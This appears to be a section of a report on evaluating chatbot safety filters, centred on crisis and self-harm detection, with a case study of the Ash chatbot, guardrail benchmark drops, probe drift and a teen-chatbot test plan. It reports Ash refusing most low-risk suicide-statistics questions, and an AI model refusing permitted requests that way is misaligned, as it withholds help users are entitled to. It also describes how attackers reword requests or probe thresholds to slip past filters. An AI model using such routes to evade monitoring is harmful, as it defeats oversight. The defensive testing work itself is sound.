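*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested Ash, a mental-health chatbot from the company Slingshot AI, on published prompts and on real conversations. Ash is meant to recognise a crisis and offer help. A separate two-stage filter reads the user's messages. The first stage flags anything that might be relevant, and in the second a slower language model checks those flags. If the model confirms a flag, the user sees a banner with crisis resources, and the system monitors Ash's replies more closely for up to five turns.

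Stamatis and colleagues repeated four published tests, sending each prompt or script 100 times:

- 30 questions about suicide that clinicians had graded by risk
- 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs
- a set of plainly unsafe requests
- the two scripts by Schoene and Canca, in which the user's stated purpose changes

They ran all four on the chatbot without its filter. The table gives results from the second test, in which a follow-up message claimed a harmless purpose. The six general models were GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.

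| Harmful replies | Ash | Six general models |
|---|---|---|
| First reply, all topics | 6.2% | 17–52% |
| After the follow-up, all topics | 12.3% | 31–76% |
| After the follow-up, self-harm only | 10.0% | 10.5–58% |

Ash did much better overall, but the follow-up raised its rate of harmful replies about self-harm from 0.4% to 10%, about the same as Gemini 3 Flash's.

Ash may also be too cautious. It directly answered only 5% of the lowest-risk questions, such as requests for national statistics, while the three GPT models always answered them. When asked for the best online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, it answered directly 25% of the time, compared with 74% to 100% for the other models. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that these figures could result from either careful judgement or indiscriminate avoidance.

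They then audited 20,000 real conversations from September and December 2025. A language model checked each one four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Psychologists reviewed conversations that the model had flagged but the filter had not, and confirmed 80 cases that the filter had missed. The chatbot had still offered crisis resources in 77 of these, but not in the other three, which all involved self-injury without suicidal intent.

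The whole system reportedly failed in 0.38% of the conversations the judge flagged, which implies that the judge flagged about 790. The filter alone therefore missed at least a tenth of the real cases among those conversations. Testing only the whole system would have hidden this weakness, and testing only the filter would have made Ash look much less safe than it was.

This is some of the best evidence that layers can make different mistakes, since the chatbot failed in only 4% of the cases that the filter missed. But the psychologists saw only the cases that the judge flagged, so the count leaves out any harmful conversation that the filter, the chatbot and the judge all missed.

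Clinicians looked for such conversations by reading 600 chosen at random, without knowing what the judge or the filter had decided, and found no failures. This puts the failure rate below about 0.5% of all conversations, with 95% confidence. The sample provides much weaker evidence about crises. If about 4% of conversations involve risk, as the judge's flags suggest, only about 24 of the 600 did, and finding no failures in 24 is compatible with a miss rate of up to 12%.

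The audit looked for misses, so it doesn't tell us how often the banner appeared for users who weren't at risk. The judge also raised many false alarms. In September, a conversation went to the psychologists if the judge flagged it in at least one of four readings. This sent them more conversations than they could keep up with, so the threshold rose to three flags in December.

Stamatis and colleagues emphasise that Ash failed far more often on the test prompts than in real use, but the two failure rates measure different things. On the test prompts, the filter was off and a failure was a harmful reply. In the audit of real use, the filter was on, most conversations involved no risk, and a failure was a crisis in which the user got no crisis resources. A conversation in which the banner appeared and the chatbot then gave dangerous information would count as a success in the audit. This is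 a serious omission, because the Raine case may involve that combination.

Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, and a fifth has received funding from it. The blinded review offers some protection against bias, but outsiders can't repeat the audit because the transcripts are private.

### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks

A filter can also do worse in real use than in tests. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten filters on 1,300 prompts from public datasets and 145 new ones. The best filter on the public prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard 8B, was 91.0% accurate on those but only 33.8% accurate on the new ones. The smallest drop for any filter was 6.5 points.

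These drops partly reflect how Young built the two sets. The public set includes 500 harmless prompts and the new one only 10, so a filter that rarely flags anything will score much better on the public set. We can remove this effect by calculating from Young's figures how many harmful prompts each filter caught. The results are ranges because they depend on how many of the 10 new harmless prompts each filter passed.

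| Filter | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

Qwen3Guard and WildGuard do get much worse. Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop disappears, because it caught only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Granite Guardian 3.2 had the smallest drop in accuracy, but it missed about half of the harmful prompts in both sets, so a small drop isn't enough reason to choose a filter.

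The large drops may have occurred because developers trained their filters on the public prompts, some of which date from 2022. In one case, reported in *Baszta* (2026), the developers of a Polish filter found 899 of the 900 items in a public test set in their training data and excluded that test from their results.

A filter can also overfit without being trained on the test prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on 18 datasets, many of which contained only harmful or only harmless prompts. A classifier can do well on such data by recognising which dataset a prompt comes from. When Fomin tested one of the classifiers on datasets it had not been trained on, its AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.912.

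The new prompts may also be harder. Many present a harmful request as business or research, while the public ones are often explicit. Many operators would want a chatbot to answer one of the printed examples, a question about protection against social engineering. Young accepts that the results can't prove the filters were trained on the public prompts. The new set is also small, and every test used a single message.

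In 11% to 14% of their outputs, two filters, Granite Guardian 3.2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety, replied to the prompt instead of classifying it. An operator should therefore check that a filter always returns a valid label, and decide what the system does when it doesn't.

Newer evaluations cover newer filters. *TRACE* (2026) includes Llama Guard 4, gpt-oss-safeguard and YuFeng-XGuard, which was released in 2026. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), Ming, Chen and colleagues tested several filters on threats that had got past the security company Sangfor's own filter. YuFeng-XGuard 8B had an F1 score of 86 on both a public benchmark and new role-play jailbreaks, but only 11 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty. Qwen3Guard 8B showed a similar pattern.

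The lowest scores probably reflect a gap in what the filters cover, since a developer outside China may never have thought to include territorial misinformation. Some of the authors work for Sangfor, and they chose threats that its filter had to be trained to detect. Still, operators can't assume that a newer filter with good public scores will detect the harms that matter to their users.

### What a clean result proves

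Suppose an operator tests a filter on 300 randomly chosen crisis messages and it catches them all. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of this is $(1-p)^{300}$. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

For other sample sizes with no misses, the upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of trials. Three hundred trials are too few to distinguish a filter that never misses a message from one that misses one in every 100. If the filter misses one of the 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

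The bound applies only to messages like those in the sample. Three hundred random messages from a general chatbot would probably contain no crises, so a test on them would give almost no information about misses. The trials also need to be independent. Sending 30 prompts 100 times each, as in the Ash study, gives a precise estimate for those 30 prompts, but it isn't the same as testing 3,000 different ones.

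The bound doesn't apply to an adversary who searches for a way past the filter. If one in 10,000 versions of a harmful request gets through, a test of 300 random versions has a 97% chance of finding none that do, but an attacker who automates the search or learns from each blocked attempt may well find one.

For adversaries, it makes more sense to count testers rather than messages. If 30 testers each spend 40 hours on the system and none succeeds, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% of similar testers would succeed in the same time. This assumes that they work independently and that the operator chose them at random from a larger group, which is rarely true. The estimate also doesn't apply to more skilled attackers, or to testers who have learned a method from another tester.

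### Signs of mismatch after release

After release, a filter may encounter users or attacks its developers didn't expect. An overall error rate can hide this, so the operator should break misses down by category, language and position in the conversation. Suppose a quarter of all crises occur after the twentieth message. If position made no difference, we would expect about 10 of 40 missed crises to occur that late. If reviewers find 24, the filter may be truncating long conversations, or its developer may have trained it mostly on short ones.

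A filter can miss harmful messages or block harmless ones when they differ from its training data. Before retraining, Sangfor's filter caught only 42.6% of messages asking for help with gambling, a category its training had not covered. It also blocked 66.9% of harmless messages written in an unfamiliar role-play style. An operator who tracked only missed harmful messages would have overlooked the harmless ones being blocked.

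A rise in flags among harmless users can mean that the users have changed or that the system has. To tell which, the operator can keep a fixed set of harmless messages and run it through the filter regularly. If the filter flags more of these too, something in the system has changed. If it doesn't, users' messages have probably changed, for example because of a new group of users or a popular television series about suicide.

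Updates to the chatbot are a particular risk for probes, because probes read the chatbot's activations. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then replaced the model it was reading. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 tests, and in the worst case it rose to 15%. The probe's AUROC barely changed, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the increase in false alarms.

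Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts corrected the false alarm rate in the nine tests where Shire and Kim measured its effect. But if harmful prompts chosen by an attacker made up 1% of the stored set, the reset filter flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts. The operator should therefore restrict who can edit that set.

Repeated requests from one account that score just above or below the threshold suggest that someone is looking for a way past the classifier. With a threshold of 0.7, an account whose requests score 0.95, 0.84, 0.75 and then 0.69 is more suspicious than one with a single score of 0.69. The person's motive is still unknown, so if the topic is self-harm, the system should still offer support while a human reviewer checks the account.

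Ming and colleagues look for threats that no one has named yet by finding messages unlike anything in the filter's training data. Their system groups similar messages and sends a group to staff once it has at least 30. This saves reviewers from reading every odd message, but 30 is a lot to wait for when each message may come from a person in crisis. A lower minimum for messages that mention distress would be sensible. Messages from an attacker who tries only a few times may never form a group.

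### Using real crisis conversations

Simulated conversations can't fully replace real ones, but people in crisis don't write to a chatbot to take part in a study. In the Ash study, users had agreed to share their data for research, and an ethics board at New York University found the study exempt from its usual requirements because the researchers couldn't identify anyone. People who agree may differ from those who don't. Someone who fears that a stranger will call the police is probably less likely to agree, and such users' crises are the hardest to detect.

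Removing names protects users, but a reviewer who finds someone in danger then can't contact them. In an audit of conversations from months ago, it may be too late to help anyway. In recent conversations, a reviewer could find a teenager at immediate risk, so the operator has to decide beforehand whether reviewers can reach users, and tell users what it has decided.

Consent is harder when users are teenagers, because asking parents for permission may protect a child's interests but could also reveal that the child talks to a chatbot about self-harm. A cautious operator could at first use only simulated conversations to represent younger users, and ask an independent ethics board to approve any use of real ones.

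An operator can test a new crisis filter by running it alongside the old one, offering support when either flags a message, and later comparing what each one caught. This is better than comparing a group of users who have the filter with a group who don't. That comparison would measure the filter's effect well, but it would mean knowingly withholding help from people at risk.

Training on real conversations creates a further risk. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) studies whether an attacker can tell that a particular conversation was in a filter's training data. For a crisis filter, that could reveal that someone had been suicidal. The experiments used small training sets and synthetic conversations, so we don't know how serious the risk is for commercial filters. An operator can reduce the risk by using real conversations only for testing and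 by not showing users the filter's exact scores.

### A test plan for a chatbot open to teenagers

This plan is for the general chatbot in the earlier threat model, which anyone aged 13 or over can use. The sample sizes are suggestions. Before testing starts, the operator should write down what result would delay the release. It should also keep the test cases away from anyone who trains the filters.

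| Test | Cases | Number | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary use | Random messages from users who agreed to share them | 30,000 | False alarms, to within about 0.1 points if the rate is near 1%; staff need to read only the flagged messages |
| 2. Difficult harmless messages | Questions from students, novelists, nurses and worried friends | 1,000 | False alarms, and what each person received |
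| 3. Open crises | Different messages that state the crisis, half in teenagers' language | 300 | Misses; none means a rate below about 1% |
| 4. Slang and hints | Different messages, labelled by at least two clinicians | 600 | Misses, to within about 2.4 points if the rate is near 10% |
| 5. Distress with evasion | Simulated users who reword requests, change their reason or return in a new conversation | 300 profiles, one scenario each | Whether the user got information about methods, whether they got support, and how late |
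| 6. Distress mixed with an attack | Messages that should trigger both kinds of filter | 300 | Whether the system withheld the content and also offered support |
| 7. Adaptive adversaries | Adult testers who see what the system blocks | 30 on self-harm, 30 on weapons and hacking, 40 hours each | How many succeed, and how long the first success takes |
| 8. After release | Conversations from users who opted in | 20,000 screened by a model each quarter, and 600 random ones read by clinicians | Misses by category and turn, harmful replies, and false alarms |

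The operator should run tests 1 to 4 on each filter alone and then on the whole system. It should run tests 5 to 8 on the whole system and record every layer's decision. After any update to the chatbot or a filter, it should repeat tests 1 to 4, adding new cases each time so that developers can't gradually tune the system to the old ones.

The adversarial test takes the most time, at 2,400 hours. A smaller operator could use 10 testers per topic, but if none of them succeeded, the upper bound would be about 26% instead of 10%. If the company that supplies its chatbot has already published strong results for the same filters, the operator would do better to cut back on the weapons tests than on the self-harm tests, whose results depend much more on its own users and responses.
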